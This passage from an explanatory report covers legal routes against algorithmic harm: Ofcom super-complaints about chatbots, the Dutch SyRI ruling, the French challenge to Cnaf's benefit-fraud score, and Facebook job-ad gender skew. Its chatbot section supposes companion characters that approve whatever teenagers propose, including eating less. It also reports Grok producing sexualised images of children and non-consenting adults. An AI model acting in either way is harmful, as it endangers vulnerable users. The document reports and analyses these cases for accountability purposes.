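Soon after Ofcom's update, Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, said that changes to the Crime and Policing Bill would make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. Awesome TV's *UK Slams AI Chatbots with Safety Act Rules* reports possible fines of up to 10% of global revenue. It adds that standalone chatbots might still escape full regulation, which seems to conflict with Starmer's "all". How far the changes close the gap depends on their final wording and when they take effect. Rules on illegal content would still leave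 out a lot of harmful advice that is legal.

### A complaint about one chatbot

A children's charity might suspect that an app's chatbot characters encourage teenagers who mention skipping meals to eat even less. Users of this hypothetical app design the characters, talk to them and share the conversations with one another. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) lists eight requirements for an admissible complaint, two of which are simply that it be in writing and name a contact.

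The charity must name a service that the Act regulates. This app qualifies because its sharing function makes it a user-to-user service. Under the rules as Ofcom described them in February, the complaint would fail this requirement if the company removed that function and the app neither searched the web nor produced pornography, however harmful the conversations were.

Next, the charity must identify a feature or a kind of conduct. It cannot see how the company trained or instructed the model, but it can describe a behaviour, such as the characters' tendency to approve of whatever the user proposes. It must also choose a ground, and encouraging an eating disorder fits "significant harm". The charity would be wise to argue the third ground as well, because most of the conversations are private and Ofcom may have no power over them. If it has none, Ofcom might accept the complaint but only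 pass the problem to the government.

To gather evidence, the charity's researchers might pose as 15-year-olds in 300 scripted conversations. If the character recommended eating less in 60 of them, the rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The company could not easily dismiss 60 such conversations as a fluke. The test would not show how often real teenagers get this advice, since they don't follow scripts, or that anyone became ill. The charity could add interviews with users and a clinician's statement to support its claim of a material risk.

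The charity would give Ofcom the scripts, the dates and all 300 transcripts, including the 240 harmless ones, so that Ofcom could verify the results. It may have more trouble showing that the evidence is current. Twelve months is a reasonable age limit for a survey of social media users, but a company can replace a chatbot's model several times in a year, so the charity should repeat some of the conversations shortly before it submits the complaint.

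The eighth requirement applies because the complaint concerns a single service. Ofcom must consider either that the complaint is of particular importance or that it relates to effects on a particularly large number of people. If the app has 300,000 British users, of whom 50,000 are under 18, those children are a sixth of its users. They are a small number nationally, given that 80% of British children now use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom has said that it may judge the number against a service's user base or a segment of the population, and has refused to set a threshold.

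The "particular importance" condition may not help the charity much, because Ofcom reserves super-complaints for the most severe issues, involving "widespread and significant harm", so a grave harm to a small minority on one service could fail both halves of the test. Charities raised this problem in the first consultation, and the government replied that regulations could not change the Act. The charity's easiest solution is to test a second company's chatbot. If it finds the same fault there, the complaint no longer concerns a single service or provider, and the extra test does not apply.

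Ofcom may still reject the complaint if a British court is considering any of the same matter. If another British regulator is considering part of it, Ofcom may reject at least that part. Lawsuits in America would not count. If Ofcom received the complaint on 1 February 2027 and never paused the time limits, it would have to decide by 3 March whether the charity was eligible and respond by 1 June. Ofcom thinks it is unlikely to be able to complete enforcement action within its 90 days, so the best result the charity could realistically expect in June is an investigation.

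### Why nobody had complained by July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Ofcom told a member of the public that it had not yet received any super-complaints (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). This is its latest published count. No later complaint appears to have been reported in the news by early December, though Ofcom could still be checking whether a recent one is eligible.

Six and a half months without a complaint is weak evidence that something is wrong. If organisations used the new scheme as rarely as the older consumer scheme, about 0.7 times a year, and complaints arrived at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in that time. However, far more organisations can use the online scheme, so one might have expected a higher rate. The harm had also continued. *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026) reports that Ofcom found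 in October 2026 that the new safety measures had not significantly changed the amount of harm children suffer on social media.

The delay was partly due to the late guidance. Ofcom published the final version on 10 February, so a group that waited for it had only five months to prepare a complaint before the July count. But a determined group could have started with the draft, which Ofcom had released the previous September (Ofcom, *Statement and Guidance*, 2025) and changed little.

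Cost is a plausible obstacle for small charities but a poor explanation for Which?, an experienced complainant. Which? told Ofcom that it strongly supported the scheme, though it found the draft guidance too restrictive in many places (Which?, 2025). Evidence was also sometimes available. When Ofcom opened the Grok case, Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* described a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 tweets that mentioned the chatbot.

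The Grok case suggests that organisations have a quicker way to get Ofcom's attention than a super-complaint. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, said that Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children. The formal investigation followed, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports. Ofcom was therefore prompted to act without a super-complaint. It opened the investigation a week after first contacting X, whereas a reply to a super-complaint could have taken four months. Ofcom also tells organisations that they can write to it directly. Its own investigations do not bar a super-complaint on the same subject, but they leave less reason to pay for one.

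This explanation is weaker for harms that Ofcom has not taken up, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm in private conversations. The gaps in the Act probably matter more for these harms, since a charity has little reason to work for months on a complaint that Ofcom may have to reject or pass on. Doubts about Ofcom's willingness to act may also discourage complaints. Jeremy Wright, who as a minister oversaw the policy paper behind the Act, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

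Informal contact gets Ofcom started sooner than a super-complaint would, but it sets no deadline. In October 2026, nine months after opening the X investigation, Ofcom was only entering the phase in which it would decide whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that investigators had found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. By then X had fixed a fault in its age checks, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling. A super-complaint made in January would have required Ofcom to publish a reasoned response by about May, though not necessarily a ruling on X.

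## Welfare risk scores in the Netherlands and France

An organisation that goes to court does not have to wait for a regulator to act, and it can challenge systems that consumer law does not cover. Campaigners in the Netherlands and France have gone to court over software that selects benefit claimants for fraud checks. A claimant visited by an inspector can seldom tell whether software was involved. For years, the authorities in both countries refused to reveal how the system then in use worked. The Dutch campaigners won without ever seeing the system, while the French campaigners collected documents and used them to build a discrimination case.

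### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), was a scheme through which Dutch public bodies combined their records to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It had a legal basis from January 2014. According to the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), two or more bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, debts, education and pensions. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had complained that it was hard to think of personal data the list did not cover.

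A foundation then linked the files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model, a set of indicators chosen in advance. It decoded the matching records and passed them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which deserved investigation. The Minister sent a risk report on each record they selected to the bodies that had asked for the project. Reports stayed in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could request them.

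Nobody outside the government knew the indicators, but an earlier project gives an idea of the reasoning behind them. In 2005 officials in 65 municipalities compared the water consumption of people on social assistance with the living arrangements they had declared. A home that uses hardly any water may be empty, and one that uses a lot may house an undeclared partner. High use can also come from a leaking tap, so a discrepancy could only be a reason to investigate further.

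The government launched five SyRI projects after 2015, most of them in particular neighbourhoods of Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. Residents might not know about a project, because the law required only a notice in the Government Gazette. They could ask whether the register held a report on them, but nobody had to notify them if it did.

### Who was allowed to sue

In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch State. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, the campaign group Privacy First, the National Clients' Council (which represents benefit claimants in talks with the authorities) and an organisation that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. It also included two individuals, whom the judgment does not name. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* identifies them as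 the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The trade union confederation FNV joined later.

The court let the first four organisations sue under Article 3:305a of the Civil Code. It turned away the National Clients' Council, the body closest to the people affected, because the Council was not a legal person. It also turned away both authors because they had not produced facts making it plausible that SyRI had processed data about them. They could hardly have produced such facts, because the law required the State to disclose so little. A resident of one of the Rotterdam neighbourhoods might have had a better chance if she had seen the notice in the Gazette.

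The court required much less of the organisations than of an individual, who needed some sign that SyRI had affected him. The State objected that SyRI could not use medical data and so did not concern psychotherapists' clients. The court answered that some of those clients might appear in other data, such as records about returning to work, and that this possibility was enough for an organisation to sue.

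### A ruling without the model

The two sides disagreed about how SyRI worked. The coalition described a dragnet that used data mining and *deep learning*, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data by itself. The State said that SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree and flagged discrepancies. Anyone with the risk model could have settled the matter, and the coalition asked for an order to disclose the models from two projects. The State refused to disclose any model or indicators, arguing that citizens could adjust their behaviour to them.

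The court concluded that it could not check the State's description, and called the refusal a deliberate choice. It was willing to assume that officials were not using deep learning at the time. But the law would have allowed them to start, and the coalition had challenged the law itself.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only in accordance with the law, for a listed purpose, and as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the State had to justify the interference. The judges left open whether the law was clear enough. They accepted the country's economic well-being as a legitimate purpose and noted the State's undisputed estimates that fraud ran to hundreds of millions of euros a year. They also rejected the coalition's argument that SyRI met no pressing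 need because its projects had achieved little.

The State lost because the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion. It held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the law contained too few safeguards. Nobody outside the government could find out which facts counted against a person or whether the model used more data than it needed, so the court could not check the government's claim that the intrusion was proportionate.

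The coalition could win without evidence about the model because Article 8 put the burden of justification on the State, which could not meet it while keeping the model secret. In a discrimination claim, the secrecy would have hurt the coalition, which would first have had to produce facts that suggested discrimination.

The judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but left in place the section of the same Act that lets public bodies pool their data. They agreed with the State that it should use new technology against fraud. They did not find that the model was biased, and could hardly have done so, since they had not seen it. The ruling is therefore narrower than Privacy First's announcement that the government had to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis.

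Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had sent the court a brief warning of threats to human rights, "in particular for the poorest in society", according to a note by the American Society of International Law. His press release, published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), called the judgment one of the first anywhere to stop a welfare authority from using such technology.

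### What the Dutch authorities did next

The lawsuit seems to have had some effect before the judgment. Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling* reports that Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case. Privacy First was a claimant, and the municipalities may have had other reasons, but its account is plausible because a city has little to gain from using a controversial tool that a court may soon forbid.

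The State did not appeal, so the coalition had its final result 22 months after the summons. This was faster than the super-complaints that led to long inquiries, but it came six years after the law took effect. The ruling also did not end the linking of government data. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data sharing by partnerships of public and private bodies, including those that fight financial and organised crime. Opponents had nicknamed the bill "Super SyRI". The government could pursue it because the court had objected to secrecy and a lack of safeguards, which a new law could claim to fix.

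### How the French score works

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), France's national family benefits fund, oversees 101 local funds. They pay family, housing and income benefits to 13.8 million households with 32 million people, almost half the population. La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group, says that Cnaf's algorithm analyses data about all 32 million people every month and calculates more than 13 million scores, one for each household's file.

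The score ranks households by the risk that they have received at least €600 too much over six months. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) explains that the model uses logistic regression, an old statistical method that is much easier to inspect than most modern AI. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Each characteristic of a household multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the *odds ratio*:

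odds of an overpayment = baseline odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

A ratio above 1 raises the score and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The version in use since January 2026 has two formulas because the fund began to pre-fill claimants' income declarations in March 2025. One formula, with 17 variables, covers the months before that change. The other has 11 and covers the months after it, and the program then combines the two results. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief of 30 January 2026, lists many of the ratios, including these:

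| Characteristic of the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant's partner is not working | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits of €200–1,400 a month in total | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Benefits of more than €1,400 a month in total | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit of more than €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to minimum income in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
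| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

None of these numbers is dramatic, but they multiply. Take a couple in which one partner works for about the minimum wage, which has a ratio of 1.1 in the older formula, and the other does not work. They receive an in-work benefit of €300 a month and €500 in benefits altogether. If everything else about them is neutral, the older formula gives

1.3 × 1.1 × 2.7 × 1.5 ≈ 5.8

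A household that earns twice the minimum wage and is otherwise neutral gets an odds multiplier of 0.5, so the first couple's odds are nearly twelve times as high. With an illustrative baseline of a 2% chance of overpayment, the formula would give the couple a 10.6% chance and the better-off household a 1.0% chance.

The couple may not have done anything wrong or even made a mistake. A benefit that depends on fluctuating income gives a claimant more chances to declare the wrong amount, so the model may be quite good at finding overpayments and still send most inspectors to poor households. Much of the French lawsuit is about whether the model's success at finding overpayments is a defence.

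### Getting hold of the code

Cnaf did not hide that it scored claimants. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, authorised the system in March 2010, and a journal article described it in 2013. But outsiders did not have the variables or the weights, and an individual was unlikely to get them by asking about her own case. A 2016 law requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them, and the member of parliament Paula Forteza, in *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, asked the government how Cnaf was applying it. Cnaf can argue, however, that the score decides nothing, because it maintains that a human chooses whom to check.

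La Quadrature du Net used a more general right, which lets anyone in France ask a public body for its administrative documents, even if the documents don't affect them. If the body refuses, the person can go to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), which gives a non-binding opinion. The exhibits to the group's brief show that Cnaf wrote to the CADA on 7 December 2022, that the CADA gave its opinion eight days later, and that Cnaf released parts of the code for old versions of the algorithm in March 2023. The coalition's exhibits also include a list of the variables and odds ratios in the 2010 and 2014 versions, which let outsiders calculate the score a given household would have received.

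La Quadrature du Net published its report on 27 November 2023, according to *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question in which the member of parliament Catherine Couturier asked the government how it would correct the algorithm and compensate claimants. A week later, journalists from Le Monde and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports explained the methods of their own investigation. The exhibits contain a technical manual for the 2018 model, which was then in use, but not the model's weights.

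The most useful document was a study by Cnaf's own statistics department, completed in October 2025, of the kinds of claimant that the fund's models targeted. Cnaf gave it to the ethics committee it had set up that year, which included associations of benefit claimants. Some of the organisations suing Cnaf sat on the committee, and others had requested the study under the law on administrative documents. The fund expressed surprise when the coalition filed the study with the court in December. The coalition replied that nobody had marked it confidential and that any member of the public could have requested it.

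On 15 January 2026, three years and one month after the CADA's opinion, Cnaf published the complete code of its new model, which it had never done for a model in use. Five days later, according to the coalition, the fund told the court that the code of the current version had to stay secret and did not mention that it had just published the new model's code. The weights of the 2018 model, which Cnaf was using when the lawsuit began, were still unavailable. La Quadrature du Net formally requested them on 28 January and had no answer when it filed its brief on 30 January. Two days is a short time for a public body to respond, but the group had been trying for years to get the code in use.

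Campaigners can collect proof by requesting documents, which takes persistence and some legal knowledge but no permission from a judge. The process is slow, and in 2023 the campaigners were studying weights from 2010 and 2014 while a later model was being used to select people for inspection. Requests can also produce only documents that exist. If Cnaf's statisticians had never compared the high scorers with claimants as a whole, nobody could have requested the result.

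### The case before the Conseil d'État

The coalition first asked Cnaf's director to withdraw the scoring system. The director did not reply, and under French law that silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024, as La Quadrature du Net's *Requête introductive d'instance* explains. In October fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the refusal and order the fund to end the scoring. The claimants are all organisations, including Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and associations of social workers, disabled people and the unemployed.

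By January 2026, ten more organisations had joined, including the CGT trade union and European groups such as EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. La Quadrature du Net presents all 25 as plaintiffs, though its brief describes the newcomers as interveners, who support a case brought by others.

The coalition relies partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the bank making the loan relies heavily on it. The coalition argues that the same reasoning applies to Cnaf's scores. Inspectors receive lists of files ranked by score and check almost all of those in the top 1%, according to the minutes of an ethics committee meeting in November 2025.

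Cnaf answers that inspectors do not see the scores directly, that only the opening of a check could count as a decision, and that a decision must be a formal administrative act. The coalition's reply to the last point seems right, because "decision" in the GDPR has a meaning in EU law that does not depend on French categories. The coalition also argues that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, Cnaf would not need to process the data of 32 million people to calculate it. This goes a little too far, because a score could be useful to inspectors without settling whom they check. But the minutes suggest that the score does settle this near the top of the list.

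The judges in The Hague had faced a similar question, but they decided the SyRI case without ruling on Article 22. They did find that a SyRI risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation followed.

The coalition's other main claim is discrimination, which French law forbids on grounds that include family situation and economic vulnerability. It argues that the model discriminates directly whenever a variable tied to one of these grounds has an odds ratio above 1, as the variable for having a partner out of work does. Cnaf replies that it needs this information to calculate benefits, which is true but does not explain why it should also use the information to choose whom to inspect. A harder question for the court is whether every variable on the coalition's list amounts to a protected characteristic. For example, the coalition counts a recent move into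 self-employment as a sign of economic vulnerability, but many self-employed people would not consider themselves vulnerable.

### What the internal study shows

For *indirect* discrimination, the coalition has to show that an apparently neutral method puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It relies on the 2025 study, which covered all claimants in 2024 and compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with claimants as a whole. By the coalition's account, the study found too many of the following in the top group, under both the 2018 model and the new one:

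- recipients of minimum income, housing benefit and the allowance for disabled children
- lone parents, and especially lone mothers
- households in which the claimant or partner was unemployed, or with an income no higher than the minimum wage
- households with a foreign partner, and those with a claimant or partner from outside the EU

The findings on nationality and sex are striking because the new model uses neither as a variable. It does use low or unstable income, which could explain the findings if foreign nationals and lone mothers are more likely to have such incomes.

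Judging by the coalition's own brief, the statisticians in this study recorded who was over-represented, and the coalition describes that result as discrimination. La Quadrature du Net makes a stronger claim, that Cnaf recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects in the study. Cnaf has not conceded this, and it told the court that its own department's study was neither reliable nor significant.

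The coalition can partly answer this because the study covered every claimant, which rules out an unrepresentative sample. However, the fund made only about 254,000 checks because of a high score in 2021, equal to 1.9% of households rather than 5%. If lone mothers made up 30% of the top 5%, their share of the 1.9% could in principle be anything from zero to 79%. The coalition thinks the over-representation is extremely unlikely to disappear higher up the list. It is probably right, since the characteristics that put a household in the top 5% also tend to raise its score further.

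A more serious gap is that the comparison is with all claimants, not with those the fund had overpaid. If overpayments are more common among lone mothers, even a perfectly accurate model would give them higher scores. Accuracy would not be a complete defence, because the law requires the fund to have a legitimate aim and to use a method that is appropriate and necessary. The coalition maintains that the score is less efficient than other kinds of check and that the GDPR places the burden of proving otherwise on Cnaf.

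The Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that deals with discrimination, also supported the coalition in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion confirmed serious discrimination. According to the coalition's brief, the Défenseur also saw no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation. The opinion does not bind the judges, but they have now heard the argument from a public body as well as from campaigners.

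The new model could have made the case pointless, because the coalition had challenged a 2024 refusal to withdraw a system whose main component Cnaf replaced in 2026. But under a November 2021 ruling of the Conseil d'État, claimants can ask the judges, as a fallback, to decide whether a regulation has become unlawful because of changes since the case began. This is valuable when software changes while a case is pending. The coalition used it to ask the judges to strike down the scoring from 1 January 2026 even if they thought the earlier version lawful.

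La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and no ruling or referral seems to have been reported by early December.

### The fund's defence

Cnaf's general argument for the score is that claimants declare much of the information about their income, family and housing themselves, the rules are complicated, and people make mistakes, which checks can correct. The local funds paid out €108.6 billion in 2024. Some checks lead the fund to pay claimants money they had missed. But the model selects files for likely overpayments, so inspectors find underpayments in those files only by chance.

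The fund also stresses that it makes little use of the score, saying that the model selected fewer than 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024. Most of the 31.5 million were automatic comparisons with other public records, which a claimant may never notice. Of the 2.5 million checks in which an inspector asked for documents or met the claimant, the model selected 6.5%, or about 160,000. Other checks start from inconsistencies in a file, reports from other bodies or random selection. Cnaf says that a person always makes the final choice and may consider practical matters, such as the route of home visits.

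The new model's designers left out nationality, gender, address and place of residence to reduce the risk of discrimination. They also left out how often claimants contact the fund or log in to their accounts, and any earlier checks or disputes. They kept economic circumstances because the fund considers their use unavoidable, and chose logistic regression so that people could see how each variable affects the score. Cnaf presents the ethics committee, a charter on algorithms and the published code as further safeguards. It says the introduction of pre-filled declarations made a new model necessary. The committee first met five months after the coalition sued, so the lawsuit may have influenced the design and the decision to publish, but the fund does not say so.

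In court, Cnaf has admitted that the score targets poorer households more than richer ones "by construction", but says it targets those with no income at all less. It argues that selecting people at random, or by the size of the payment, would put a different amount of pressure on certain groups. The coalition treats the admission as proof of indirect discrimination. Yet Cnaf has a point about the alternatives, since other ways of choosing people can also be unfair. In a separate case announced in November, La Quadrature du Net (2026) challenges the arrangements under which the police request several thousand benefit checks a year. It says that the police need only suspect someone and that the practice falls particularly on young people from ethnic minorities. Ending the score would not by itself make the checks fair, and when police officers choose whom to check based on suspicion, there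 is no source code to publish.

A better test would be to compare the overpaid money found through checks selected by the score with the amount found through random checks of the same kind. In April 2026 Cnaf reported that the local funds had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but these headline totals cover every kind of check and so do not allow that comparison.

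### Publishing a model changes the argument

The Dutch coalition's main argument, which was about secrecy, would be hard to use against the new French model. Cnaf has disclosed much of what the Dutch State refused to disclose, and judges and claimants can read the model's variables and weights with some effort. Its opponents now have to argue that the model's contents make it unlawful. This requires much more evidence, but winning would have a greater effect, because a government that loses over secrecy can publish its model and keep using it, whereas a finding of discrimination would oblige it to change how it selects people.

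Publication will also test the Dutch State's reason for secrecy, which was its fear that citizens would adapt their behaviour once they knew the indicators. Some of the French variables are easy to misreport, such as whether a couple lives together. Others come from the fund's own payment records, and few people will turn down a benefit to lower their score. If claimants learn to evade the model, inspectors should find fewer overpayments in the files it selects from 2026 onwards.

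Both coalitions benefited from suing the state. Article 8 of the Convention binds governments but does not directly bind companies, so a private lender or recruiter would not have to justify its secrecy as the Dutch State did. The French law on administrative documents also gives no one the right to demand the code of an ordinary commercial product. Groups that suspect a company's algorithm of discrimination therefore have to find evidence in other ways.

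## Job advertisements on Facebook

Outsiders cannot demand a private company's code, but they can sometimes test its software as customers. Anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook, which then tells the buyer how many men and women saw it. Campaigners used these figures to show that Facebook's software sent advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for nursery staff mostly to women, although the buyer had not asked it to target either sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have since ruled that this is sex discrimination.

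Users had almost no chance of noticing it themselves. Unlike a rejected applicant, a woman who never sees the mechanic's job has no rejection letter or decision to appeal against, and she has no list of the advertisements other people received. She could compare her feed with a male friend's, but two people's feeds differ for many reasons. Even if she found out about one vacancy, she would still have to show that she would have applied and got the job.

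### How an advertisement loses half its audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see the advertisement, how much to spend and what the advertisement should achieve, such as clicks on a link. The people who may see it, called the *eligible audience*, usually far outnumber those the budget can reach, so Facebook must choose among them. It holds an auction for each space on a user's screen and favours advertisements that the user seems likely to click on. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, it does this because advertisers bid more readily for people who will click, and the platform spends their budgets faster.

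Suppose an employer offers €0.50 a click for an advertisement for a mechanic, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. Showing it to a thousand men is worth 1,000 × 0.02 × €0.50 = €10, and showing it to a thousand women is worth €7.50. If rival advertisers offer €9 per thousand for both men and women, the employer wins every showing to a man and none to a woman. In real auctions, predictions and rival bids vary from user to user, but a modest difference in predicted clicks can still produce a very lopsided audience.

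Facebook's main public defence has been that its system shows people relevant advertisements. In 2021 a spokesperson said that the system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". In the example, though, women would supply 15 of every 35 clicks, or 43%, if equal numbers of men and women saw the advertisement, yet the system shows it to no women. Because the system learns from clicks, it then collects little evidence that might correct a low prediction for women.

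Advertising prices can skew an audience by sex even when men and women are equally likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias*, studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because advertisers compete for young women, which makes them more expensive to reach. Price cannot explain why campaigners found some job advertisements going almost entirely to women, since higher prices would push every job advertisement away from them. Predictions of who would click probably explain much of that pattern.

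### Buying advertisements as a test

The problem was known before Global Witness, the campaign group behind the European complaints, took it up. According to Journalismfund.eu's *Automated discrimination*, American researchers had already found a similar skew by race, and a team of journalists repeated the experiment in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain. In all five countries, Facebook showed childcare jobs almost exclusively to women and truck-driving jobs almost exclusively to men. The effect also appeared on Google, but was possibly smaller. AlgorithmWatch reports that one advertisement for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women, making its audience 93% male.

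Global Witness started looking into the subject in April 2019, when Facebook's public library of advertisements showed that only 3% of the people who had viewed an advertisement for jobs at the company were 55 or older, compared with nearly 20% of Facebook's British users. In 2021 the group paid to advertise real vacancies in Britain. It also submitted advertisements that deliberately excluded women or people over 55, and Facebook approved them after asking only for confirmation that they complied with its non-discrimination policy. Global Witness withdrew these advertisements before anybody saw them.

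The group then ran a larger test in Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023), the group specified only that the audience be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Facebook requires advertisers to choose an objective, and the group chose clicks. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, says in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the vacancies came from the job site Indeed and that the pictures and wording were gender-neutral.

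The table combines the British results with later figures from the news site Ekklesia and from *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, an announcement by the campaigners' Dutch law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

| Test | Job advertised | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Britain, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| Britain, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
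| Britain, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| All six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 91% men |
| All six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 79% women |

The make-up of Facebook's membership cannot explain these results. If 55% of British users were men, an even-handed system would have shown each of the four British advertisements to an audience that was about 55% male. Instead, the male share ranged from about 5% to 96%. Complaints come only from people who lost out, but this test avoids that problem because Facebook counted everyone who saw each advertisement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination* confirms that the figures came from the company's own Ad Manager.

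Facebook could still have replied that more men than women are qualified mechanics. An American audit in 2021 addressed this argument by comparing advertisements for similar jobs, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. It still found differences in which advertisements men and women saw. Piotr Sapieżyński, a researcher not involved in the audit, told MIT Technology Review that qualifications could not explain them (*Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*, 2021).

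Buying advertisements cannot show how many women missed a job they would have got. That number would matter in a claim for compensation, but the campaigners were asking regulators to say that the practice was unlawful. The results also apply only to advertisements bought for clicks, and an employer who pays Facebook for something else might reach a different audience.

### The Dutch ruling

Global Witness filed its first complaints in Britain in 2021, with the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The barrister Schona Jolly, who wrote the equality complaint, argued that the results raised "a strong suspicion" of a breach of the Equality Act. Four years later, HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* counted only two European rulings against the job advertising algorithm, neither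 of them British.

In June 2023 Global Witness and its partners filed four more complaints, one each with the equality body and the data protection authority in the Netherlands and in France. In the Dutch equality case, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann complained in their own names. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses alleged breaches of equal treatment law, ruled about 20 months later, on 18 February 2025.

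Meta, which owns Facebook, argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. But the Institute held that offering job advertisements on the platform is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, as Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* explains. Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook's advertising in Europe, was therefore responsible for how its system treated men and women, even though Meta was not the employer behind any of the vacancies and regardless of what the employers intended.

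The complainants had to produce facts that suggested discrimination, but they did not have to explain how the algorithm worked. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests provided such facts, so it would presume indirect discrimination unless Meta could disprove it. Meta could then no longer rely on the algorithm's secrecy, because only Meta could show what the system did. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, and many claims would therefore fail before reaching this stage.

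According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender, among other information. In *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Dotto quotes the Institute's finding that Meta had "not refuted" that the gender data could promote stereotyping.

If gender was one of the inputs, the complainants might have argued that the discrimination was direct. The Institute found indirect discrimination, which a company can try to justify. Showing people relevant advertisements may well be a legitimate aim, but Meta would find it harder to argue that such a lopsided audience was necessary, because by then it was already correcting the delivery of some advertisements in the United States.

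The Institute also said that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes users and to take measures to neutralise this. That goes further than a ban on using gender as an input, which might achieve little because other information, such as the pages someone follows, can stand in for gender. The French benefits fund removed sex from its model, but its own statisticians still found too many lone mothers among the highest scorers.

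The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, because the advertisements reached some age groups more than others, but the Institute did not find any. Its ruling is not binding, so HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* overstates the Institute's powers when it says that the Institute "ordered" Meta to change the algorithm. Dotto reports that judges would have to consider the Institute's findings if the dispute went to court. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told her that the data protection authority could also impose fines or order changes.

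### The French ruling

Two women's rights organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, brought the French complaint, working with Global Witness. They submitted it to the Défenseur des droits, the authority that later supported the campaigners against the benefits fund's risk score. The authority took 28 months to rule. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) dates the ruling to 10 October 2025.

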